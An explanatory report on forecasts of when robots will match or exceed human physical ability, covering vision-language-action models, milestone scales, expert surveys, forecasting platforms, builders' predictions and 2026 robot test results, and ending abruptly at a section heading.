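# When robots will match and surpass human physical ability, and whether one developer could gain a decisive lead

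## What counts as human-level and superhuman for a robot

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, drone, self-driving car or humanoid robot. A humanoid has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, so that it can work in places built for people. Researchers, companies and investors disagree by decades about when such machines will do physical work as well as people. They also disagree about whether the first developer to get there could turn its lead into lasting dominance. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because "human-level" can describe anything from a machine that folds one kind of shirt to one that could replace every manual worker.

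### How a present-day robot works

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on them. Sensors such as cameras and joint-position gauges take readings, a control system uses them to select an action, and actuators such as motors and grippers carry it out. A robot doesn't need AI. Surgeons steer some surgical robots remotely, and early robot vacuum cleaners ran without AI. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place embodied AI in the overlap between classical robots and AI agents, which are software that pursues goals with some autonomy. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing technique.

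The control system in many of the newest robots is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model works roughly as follows.

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply the current view and a few frames from the preceding seconds. The joints report their positions.
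2. A large network, which the company adapted from an existing model of images and text, processes all this together with the instruction. For a broad instruction such as cleaning a kitchen, a higher-level model supplies the next small step, for example opening the fridge. Another model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into a chunk of 50 movement steps.
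4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target position. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the steps before it switches to a fresh chunk, which means that it replans two or three times a second.

Training begins with imitation. People steer robots through a task remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(a | o, C), the log-probability that the network assigns to the recorded movements a, given the sensor readings o and the context C, which includes the instruction. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot trained only by imitation can at best equal its demonstrations, and that its errors compound because each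 mistake takes it further from the situations in those demonstrations.

Their remedy is practice. The robot attempts the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. Each time step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the score still to come, which amounts to estimating how many steps remain until success. The researchers can then compute the advantage of a movement:

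A = (points over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

A positive advantage means things went better than V predicted. The researchers label movements "positive" if their advantage exceeds a set threshold, along with all human corrections, and label the rest "negative". They retrain the model on everything, then prompt it for positive movements when they deploy the robot. This lets the robot learn from bad attempts without imitating them. This second stage matters for superhuman ability because it gives a robot a way to become faster and steadier than the people who steered it.

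These laboratories still set modest standards for success. Amin and colleagues gave their robot 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it, which takes a person a fraction of that time. They therefore report throughput, the number of successes per hour, separately from the success rate. Ai and colleagues report that their model matched people at folding a shirt with an unfamiliar robot, but those people were expert operators steering the robot remotely, on their first attempts, rather than folding by hand.

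### A ladder of milestones

Five milestones, in rising order of difficulty, cover most of what forecasters have in mind:

1. One task in a known place.
2. Most household tasks in an unfamiliar home, with about 80% success.
3. Most manual jobs at human speed and reliability.
4. All physical work, more cheaply than people can do it.
5. Better than the best people at everything physical.

Robots reached the single-task milestone decades ago, and in many factories they went well past human ability. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel et al., 2025) cites a claim by a representative of the robot maker FANUC that its robots in one Japanese factory build a new robot every 80 seconds. That is superhuman performance in the narrow sense, but it depends on engineers fixing the position of every part in advance, and the robots cannot adapt when something moves.

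The household milestone comes from Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, who calls it robotics' "ChatGPT moment" after the chatbot whose 2022 release set off the boom in language models. Speaking in Beijing in August 2026, he described a robot that enters an unfamiliar household and completes about 80% of tasks on voice or text commands, according to Baptista, Park and Chen's Reuters report, *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*. A year earlier, his definition was a humanoid that could smoothly hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a crowd in an unfamiliar place, according to Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025). The 80% figure appears by November 2025 in City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). Jungco's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near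 'ChatGPT Moment'* (2026) reports a stricter version that requires 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, with no training for the particular setting.

None of these versions includes a list of tasks, a time limit or a cap on the damage a robot may do in the 20% of cases where it fails. The definition of a "task" also matters a lot. A robot that succeeds at each step of a five-step chore 80% of the time finishes the whole chore about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

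A robot could meet Wang's definition of the household milestone and still be too unreliable for most manual jobs. Early warehouse robots show how wide that gap can be. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that in 2015 researchers reached 80% accuracy at grasping objects, about 40% of failed picks needed a person, and each stoppage lasted around six minutes. At those rates, 100 picks would bring 48 minutes of stoppage. A 99% success rate would reduce that to 2.4 minutes, but 99% was often still too low to justify the cost, and companies aimed for 99.99%, which would cut failures by another factor of 100.

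The cost milestone depends on prices as well as skill. Suppose a robot costs c dollars an hour, including supervision, and does a fraction q of the work a person does in that time. It undercuts a wage w when c/q is less than w. A robot that costs $10 an hour and works at half human speed undercuts only workers who cost more than $20 an hour, so the same machine can meet the milestone in one country and miss it in another. Being better than the best people at everything is a separate condition, because a robot could outperform every surgeon and bricklayer and still be too expensive to use for bricklaying.

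### Published scales of robot autonomy

Several organisations have drawn up graded scales. In *Overview of current AI capabilities*, experts convened by the OECD rated the robots of November 2024 at level 2 of 5 for manipulation (handling objects) and for general robotic intelligence. These ratings predate both of the Physical Intelligence models described above. On the manipulation scale, a level 4 robot can do tasks such as unloading a dishwasher within tight time limits, but less efficiently than a human. A level 5 robot matches a skilled person in any setting, even at helping someone to dress.

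Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, define five levels by commercial viability. Level 0 is scripted motion, level 1 is picking and placing varied items, level 2 is moving about in the open world, level 3 is low-skill manipulation, and level 4 is tasks that depend on sensing force, such as finding a phone in a pocket. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, grade humanoids from IR-L0 to IR-L4 by autonomy, task difficulty, adaptability and social understanding. The China Institute of Electronics has issued a standard that also has four dimensions and five levels, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025).

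The match with the ladder is rough and partly a matter of judgement:

| Milestone | OECD, manipulation | Knuhtsen and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task in a known place | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | IR-L0 to IR-L1 |
| Most household tasks, unfamiliar home | about 4 | 3 and part of 4 | about IR-L3 |
| Most manual jobs at human speed and reliability | 5 | 4 or beyond | part of IR-L4 |
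| All physical work, more cheaply than people | no level | no level | no level |
| Better than the best people at everything | no level | no level | no level |

The scales in the lower half of the table do not all measure the same thing. Long and colleagues put industrial welding robots on their lowest level, no matter how fast or precise the weld, because the machines make no decisions of their own. Their highest level requires empathy and ethical reasoning, which a robot could lack and still lay pipe better than any plumber. Autonomy and performance are different, so a forecast about one does not apply to the other. None of the three scales extends past human ability, so anyone who predicts when robots will become superhuman also has to define the term.

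### Moravec's paradox

Clearing a stranger's kitchen table ranks far above building cars, which fits a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. The classic statement is in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, where Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade.

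Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Natural selection has highly refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but it has worked on abstract reasoning only very recently. People use the older skills without conscious effort, so they assume those skills are simple. Moravec did not think the gap was permanent, and he predicted in the same book that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years.

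Unitree's robots seem to fit the pattern. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a speech in which Wang, the company's founder, conceded that its robots, which can do backflips, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for every new task. A rival explanation is that language models had the internet's text to learn from and robots have had no equivalent. If missing data is the main cause, robots could catch up quickly once somebody collects enough of it, but more data will help less if physical skill is intrinsically the harder problem.

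### Capability, cost, numbers and adoption

Forecasts often conflate four quantities: what a robot can do, what it costs, how many robots factories make, and how many employers or households use them regularly. For example, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) pairs Wang's forecast of a breakthrough in capability with annual shipments of perhaps a million units in a single sentence, though neither implies the other. Deliveries can also be high without much adoption. According to Baptista and colleagues, a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 humanoids delivered by China in the first half of 2026, but most of Unitree's customers were universities and research institutions, and humanoids remained less efficient than workers in most applications.

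Robots can also be capable but not widely used. The Stanford review lists average humanoid prices of up to $200,000 in 2024, short battery life and safety concerns as barriers to household use. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned future imports of foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds. In a paper on AI and occupations, the OECD (2026) notes more generally that actual effects depend on regulation, organisational change and social choice as well as capability.

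### Lead and decisive strategic advantage

Wang told the November 2025 forum that whoever reached his 80% milestone within a year or two would undoubtedly lead the world in embodied AI. A developer lead in this sense is the time between one company or country reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching the same one. If one firm reaches the household milestone in January and the next does so in September, the lead is eight months. The comparison has to use the same milestone for both firms, because the firm that ships the most robots may not have the most capable ones.

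A decisive strategic advantage is far more than market leadership or an ordinary military edge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe a project whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He was writing about machine superintelligence in general, and he treated whether the holder would use the advantage as a separate question. How much a lead matters depends on how fast capability or output grows while it lasts. With a doubling time d, a lead of length L puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A six-month lead is therefore a factor of 1.4 if output doubles every year and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

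A country can have a large lead in robotics even if none of its companies does. Baptista and colleagues report that Unitree ranks second in the world in humanoid shipments, and its founder says it is "lagging behind" in applying AI models to real work. A Chinese industry body credits China as a whole with 97% of global shipments. That lead covers only some layers of the technology. According to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, Chinese firms build the robots, but the American chip maker Nvidia supplies foundation models and simulation software, and Chinese makers still rely on Western and Japanese firms for high-end components. The difference between a national lead and a company's lead also matters for dominance, because a government can pool or seize what its companies know, and a company ahead of its domestic rivals is still subject to its government.

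Dominance could also arise inside a country. Perlo and colleagues argue that embodied AI would make employers less dependent on workers and so less responsive to them, and that the resulting concentration of power might even make a coup easier. A group that gained power this way would control only one state, far short of Bostrom's threshold unless that state could already dominate the others.

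## What surveys, forecasting platforms and robot builders predict

Published forecasts of when robots will match people range from 2026 to 2098. Much of the spread comes from the choice of milestone, but the forecasters also differ in expertise and incentives. Surveyed AI researchers gain little from predicting an early date, though they may know nothing about robots. Robot builders know the machines best, but they raise money from investors who expect the machines to work soon.

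### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest body of survey evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Her team surveyed AI researchers about the pace of progress in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth and latest edition.

The 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, and the team published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, and about 10% replied. All six are general AI and machine-learning venues, and none specialises in robotics. The team also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

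The questions have hardly changed between editions, so the answers are fairly comparable over time. Two of them concern complete automation, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the terms roughly as follows:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

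Respondents must judge whether machines could do the work and ignore whether anyone would adopt them. Both definitions include physical work, so they roughly match the cost milestone plus all office work.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date barely moved by the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 50% date for full automation of labour fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. It has since fallen to 2098. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from over a century in 2022 to 56 years.

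It is also hard to explain why survey respondents expect full automation later than high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi quotes Grace and her colleagues on why this puzzled them in 2023. Portfolio reports that they still cannot fully explain the gap, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

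The order of the questions is one likely cause. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimate dates for particular jobs and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

The 2016 answers count against another possible explanation, which is that "intelligence" makes people think of software and "labour" makes them think of bodies, so the gap measures the extra time that robots need. Respondents then expected machines to outperform surgeons by 2053, but did not expect all jobs to be automated until the 2130s, about 120 years after the survey. Surgery is among the most demanding manual jobs, so manual skill was probably not what they thought would delay full automation by another eighty years or so.

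Researchers have also given dates for single physical tasks. In 2016 they gave an even chance that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee. Robots were still much slower that year, and the robot that Amin and colleagues described in 2025 was allowed 200 seconds for one garment. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027 and retail workers by 2031. The milestones that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* highlights as at least 50% likely by 2028 are all digital: building a payment site, writing a song that passes for a popular musician's, and fine-tuning a language model.

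The headline dates are less solid than they look, because they depend on how the team asks and on how analysts combine the answers. Some respondents give the years in which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the probability after a fixed number of years, and they tend to produce later dates. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve F_i(t) to the pairs from person i, which gives that person's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, and then averages the curves of all n respondents:

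F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Averaging can also hide disagreement between respondents. If half were nearly certain of 2030 and the other half nearly certain of 2090, the average would stay close to 50% for six decades, and a small change in the curves could move the headline date by decades.

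The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are overrepresented. For robots, the surveys are therefore better evidence of the direction in which forecasts are moving than of a particular date. AI researchers have moved their forecasts for complete automation earlier in each edition since 2022, but their own estimates of when it will come still differ by half a century.

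A second survey date, 2050, is for AI that can do office work, whether or not it can move objects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

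The panel may be too cautious about software. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Even if the panel is too cautious about software, its forecasts about robots aren't necessarily too cautious.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. It hosts a ten-question series called Epoch AI Robotics, but people more often quote two broader Metaculus questions. In a copy dated 26 July 2026, the forecast dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

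The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a text-only conversation test, a language-comprehension test and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game. The stronger one requires one system to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour conversation test, with images and sound, against judges who are trying to expose it
- answer difficult questions across many academic subjects
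- solve programming problems
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot.

It is tempting to read the four years between the two dates as the time that robotics needs. But the tests of conversation, knowledge and programming are also harder in the second question, and any of them could be what forecasters expect to take longest. The general system arrives only when the slowest of the four parts does:

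T(general) = max(T(conversation), T(knowledge), T(programming), T(robot))

The date for the whole is the latest of the dates for its parts, so a consistent forecaster's median for the model car alone can be no later than the median for the whole, and it could be much earlier. October 2032 is therefore at most an upper limit on when these forecasters expect the assembly task to be done. Assembling a model car is also only one task on one table, far short of the household milestone.

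Metaculus forecasters give a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. That figure comes from a copy of the forecast dated 21 July 2026, when 112 people had taken part. Among their reasons for optimism are the low prices of existing robots and Chinese government support, while the need for teleoperation in complex tasks is a reason for doubt. Unitree's G1 humanoid already sells for $13,500, so learning new tasks is the harder condition to meet. The question's title sets no minimum for how many tasks the robot must learn, how fast or how reliably, so a robot could settle the question as "yes" and still be useless in most homes.

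A Metaculus question from 2023 asks when the general public will judge a humanoid robot indistinguishable from a human. In a March 2025 copy of the page, its 63 forecasters gave a median of 2050, with the middle half of the probability between 2037 and 2073. Passing as human is a different achievement from doing useful work such as plumbing, because it depends at least as much on skin, faces and conversation, which a robot doesn't need for that work.

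### Robot builders and their critics

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that robots with human-level abilities would arrive that year, one of the earliest dates predicted. That looks very unlikely for most manual jobs, because humanoids still lagged far behind workers in August. Huang didn't list the tasks he meant, so nobody will be able to judge in January 2027 whether he was right.

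Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, said in January 2026 that Optimus would be better than the best human surgeons in about three years. This is one of the few dated predictions of superhuman ability, in the narrow sense, and other people could test it. Musk has a personal stake in the robot's success, because Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him in November 2025 that depends partly on delivering a million robots.

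Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household entirely by itself was 2030. This is a higher bar than the household milestone, which a robot could meet while failing at a fifth of its tasks.

Wang Xingxing of Unitree is less definite. In 2025 he predicted that his "ChatGPT moment" was one to five years away, according to Yicai's report of a speech, or three to five, according to zhangxinyue's report. Together, these ranges cover 2026 to 2030, although his definition of the moment became more demanding during 2025.

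Other Chinese builders use "ChatGPT moment" differently, to mean a breakthrough to mass adoption. CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* covers a panel on the subject at the Boao Forum for Asia on 25 March 2026. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Daxiao Robotics, said the breakthrough could come in as little as two years if developers collect far more data and make good use of simulation. Shao Hao, chief expert at the robotics lab of the phone maker Vivo, thought it would take closer to a decade, because cheap training data is hard to get in large amounts. Shen Dou, an executive vice president of the internet company Baidu, gave no date but said the robots' bodies still lack stability, durability and dexterity.

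Two people in the same industry, on the same stage, differed by a factor of five and disagreed mainly about data. Shao and Shen both work for companies with an interest in AI, which makes their caution a bit more informative than Wang's optimism. At a humanoid summit in Silicon Valley in December 2025, Fortune (2025) also found a good deal of scepticism that truly humanlike robots would catch on soon. It quoted Cosima du Pasquier, founder of Haptica Robotics, who said humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb".

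Not all investment analysts predict early dates either. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, known for his optimism about robots, said that a general-purpose humanoid for household chores would need about another decade of progress in both hardware and AI. That implies a date around 2035, five years after Levine's median for a more demanding milestone.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the most persistent critic. He founded companies that have put 55 million cleaning robots into homes and wheeled robots into warehouses. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, and the posts that accompany it, gives these dates for robots:

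- Dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!").
- A robot that can get around almost any US home will be an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.
- The dexterity of humanoids in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will remain unsafe near people unless somebody develops new mechanical systems.

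He made the last prediction in March 2025. In mid-2026 he said that even his dates for the home robot were probably too early, because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. He regards current demonstrations as theatre, staged on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

Brooks argues that people confuse several speeds of technological change. He thinks a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype spreads much faster. In his view, mass adoption often takes twenty years even for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale. He and Levine disagree mostly about whether learned manipulation is already close to a solid laboratory demonstration or still a decade or two away. Brooks doubts that it is close, largely because of touch.

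### The forecasts in one table

The table lists forecasts that involve physical ability, in order of date. It leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 and the weaker of the two general Metaculus milestones because neither requires a robot.

| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | January 2026 | Robots with human-level abilities | 2026 | Heads Nvidia, which supplies robot makers |
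| Wang Xingxing | 2025 | "ChatGPT moment" for robots | 2026 to 2030 | Founder of Unitree |
| Wang Xiaogang, in CNA | March 2026 | Breakthrough to mass adoption | As early as 2028 | Chairs Daxiao Robotics |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Better than the best surgeons | About 2029 | Runs Tesla; pay depends partly on robots |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video | 74% before 2030 | Scores for accuracy |
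| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Robot runs a household by itself | 2030 (median) | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | Model-car assembly plus three non-physical tests | October 2032 | Scores for accuracy |
| Adam Jonas | 2025 | Humanoid for general household chores | About 2035 | Analyst at a bank that serves investors |
| Shao Hao, in CNA | March 2026 | Breakthrough to mass adoption | About 2036 | Works at Vivo's robotics lab |
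| Brooks | January 2018 | Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Founder of robot companies |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Humanoid hands no longer "pathetic" | After 2036 | Sells wheeled robots, not humanoids |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 (50%) | Careers in AI |
| Metaculus | March 2025 | Public cannot tell a humanoid from a person | 2050 (median) | Scores for accuracy |
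| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 (50%) | Careers in AI |

The household milestone allows the fairest comparison, because several people predict something like it. Their dates run from the late 2020s to the mid-2030s, with Brooks later. They disagree by perhaps fifteen years, much less than the 72 years between the first and last rows. Almost all the dates for complete automation come from AI researchers in general, and few robot builders give one.

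Financial interest partly explains the order of the forecasts. Of the five named forecasters who predict the earliest dates, four run or helped found companies that would profit from early success, and the fifth, Huang, sells to such companies. This doesn't make them wrong, since people often found companies because they already believe the technology is close. Brooks has the opposite interest, because customers who wait for humanoids don't buy his warehouse robots.

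### How earlier predictions turned out

Musk's record on Optimus is mixed at the prototype stage and poor after that. In August 2021 he said Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year, and in September 2022 the company showed one walking on stage. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own factories in 2025. In January 2025 he told investors Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year and expected several thousand to be doing useful things by year's end. A year later he told them Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in the factories.

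Brooks reports that his predictions have held up well and that overall he was slightly too optimistic. In mid-2026 he closed two of his 2018 robot predictions about eighteen months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot would be in service carrying parcels from a van into a house and leaving them inside the front door. He wrote that nobody had a solid demonstration of even one of the tasks for elderly people. He expects both kinds of robot to take much longer.

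There are two reasons to discount this record somewhat. First, Brooks scores his own predictions, and he has a category, "hemming and hawing," for technology that looks like what companies promised but relies on hidden human help. The category is reasonable for robots, which are often teleoperated, but applying it takes judgment. Second, a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the robot arrives before then, so anyone who gave 2100 as the earliest date for every technology would have a perfect score for decades. His predictions with a closing date, such as dexterous hands by 2040, are a better test, but the important ones are still open.

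He also concedes that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years, and the total had reached 582 eight years later. This counts against his view of hardware because it shows that complex machines can sometimes scale up very quickly once they work.

Other sceptics have made testable predictions that proved wrong. The State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and one company, Figure, raised over $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* acknowledges the error but maintains that the report's doubts about finding such a product may still prove right. It recommends that forecasters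 distinguish between technical capability, repeat orders, profit per robot and willingness to invest.

A market forecast from April 2025 was even more clearly wrong. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) predicted, as its baseline, that just over 40,000 humanoids would ship in all of 2032. China alone delivered more than that in the first half of 2026, about six years earlier than forecast and within fifteen months of the forecast's publication, according to the Chinese industry count that Baptista and colleagues reported.

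There are too few cases to calculate anyone's accuracy reliably, but the forecasters made different kinds of errors. Musk expected robots to be doing useful work sooner than they were, and AI researchers in 2016 made the same mistake about laundry. The sceptics underestimated the money involved and the number of robots made. The errors by Musk and the researchers matter more for predicting when robots will be able to do manual jobs.

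### Why bank forecasts of robot numbers are not capability forecasts

Investment banks publish some of the most widely repeated forecasts about humanoids. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that about a billion would be in use by 2050. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060. Bank of America also projects that annual shipments will rise thirteenfold, from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.

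None of these numbers is tied to a test that a robot has to pass. If Chinese deliveries continue at the rate of the first half of the year, the bank's figure of 90,000 shipments for 2026 will be about right, with universities and laboratories still prominent among the buyers. The bank can be correct about shipments while robots remain worse than people at almost every job, because research budgets, entertainment and government support can sustain such sales for some years.

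A forecast of 3 billion humanoids assumes that somebody solves the capability problem, because nobody would buy one for every two or three people on Earth unless the robots did a great deal of useful work. The forecast therefore can't serve as evidence that somebody will solve it. Jonas, Morgan Stanley's analyst, treats another decade of technical progress as a condition for the household robot. If that progress takes twenty years, the number for 2050 will be lower.

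The cost projections have a similar limit. Bank of America puts the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies still spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot-stage robot. The Norwegian company 1X already rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, or about $3.12 an hour over 160 working hours. Leaving out supervision, electricity and repairs, such a robot would undercut a $15 hourly wage if it did 21% of a person's work in the same time (3.12 ÷ 15). If robots at that price are still rare in ordinary jobs, it is probably because they do less than a fifth of the work or need too much human help.

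## What robots achieve in controlled tests and competitions

Researchers can directly measure how much of a person's work a robot can do, but a success rate means little without knowing how many times the robot tried, how much time it had compared with a person, and whether it had practised in the same place with the same objects. Few published tests report all of this. The most informative results of 2026 come from real robots handling household objects, simulated chores and a road race. A humanoid has run faster than the best human runner, but robots still fail at household chores too often to do most manual jobs.

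### Real robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 can make espresso, assemble boxes, peel vegetables and replace a bin bag without extra training for each task. Ai and colleagues report that its success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. These figures come from Physical Intelligence itself, which also chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules.

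The shirt-folding test is the closest comparison with people. The model had learned to fold on light arms but was tested on a pair of industrial arms that are heavier and harder to steer, and for which the company had no folding data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, each steered the industrial arms through three attempts. Their success rate was 80.6% and the model's was 80%. With only 30 attempts, 24 successes would mean that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The 80.6% is also a little odd, because 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.

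People using the light arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The model lowered the gripper vertically on the heavy arms, which suits them better, and this shows that it wasn't replaying recorded movements. The result doesn't compare the model with folding by hand.

The company also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up or wiping a spill. The researchers report the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, which is higher than the share of jobs it finished would be. A robot that followed each instruction 90% of the time would finish only about 53% of six-instruction jobs. Some of the other scores also give partial credit. For example, the robot can earn up to nine points for making a peanut-butter sandwich,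 with points for steps such as removing the lid and cutting the bread.

π0.7 folds more laundry and builds more boxes per hour than the earlier models its researchers had specialised for those jobs, but this doesn't show how its speed compares with a human worker's.

### What the air fryer test showed

Compositional generalisation means combining known skills to do something new, as a language model does when it writes a sonnet about tax law. Robots have mostly lacked this ability. To show that π0.7 has it to some extent, the company mainly cites a robot that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although nobody had collected demonstrations of the task. The researchers later found only two relevant episodes in the training data, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*.

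Ai and colleagues write that the robot couldn't do this unfamiliar task from a single request, because it has several stages and can take up to five minutes. Instead, a person coached the robot with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", which Physical Intelligence compares to guiding someone who is using the appliance for the first time. Nobody steered the robot's arms through the task, either during coaching or afterward. The researchers then trained a higher-level model on the recorded commands so that it could issue such commands itself. With this model in place of the coach, the robot did roughly as well.

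The robot therefore carried out a plan that a person had supplied. In an unfamiliar home, it would have to work out the plan itself, or the owner would have to talk it through each new job. A robot that needs such instructions could still be commercially useful, since most people can explain how to use an air fryer but very few can record hundreds of demonstrations by remote control.

It is also unclear how new the task was. Similar appliances appear in the videos of people and the outside data that the company trained the model on, and the researchers concede that they can't say definitively which tasks it has never seen. Other results suggest that π0.7 does more than memorise, though it seems to generalise mainly over short movements. It did some shorter new tasks from a plain request, such as scooping rice into a cooker. When researchers told it to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes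 in the rubbish bin, the opposite of what its training data contained, it complied far more often than its predecessors. Removing the most varied fifth of its robot data also reduced its performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

Google DeepMind (2026) claims a wider range of bodies for Gemini Robotics 2, which it announced on 30 July 2026. The main model controls full humanoids "from feet to fingertips" as well as two-armed robots, with either hands or grippers. A second model plans tasks that last several minutes. A third is small enough to run on the robot and adapts to a new body with a few hours of data. These claims do not establish how often the robots complete their tasks. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2* reports that developers must join a waitlist for early access, which limits how many outsiders can check the claims.

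### Household chores in a simulator

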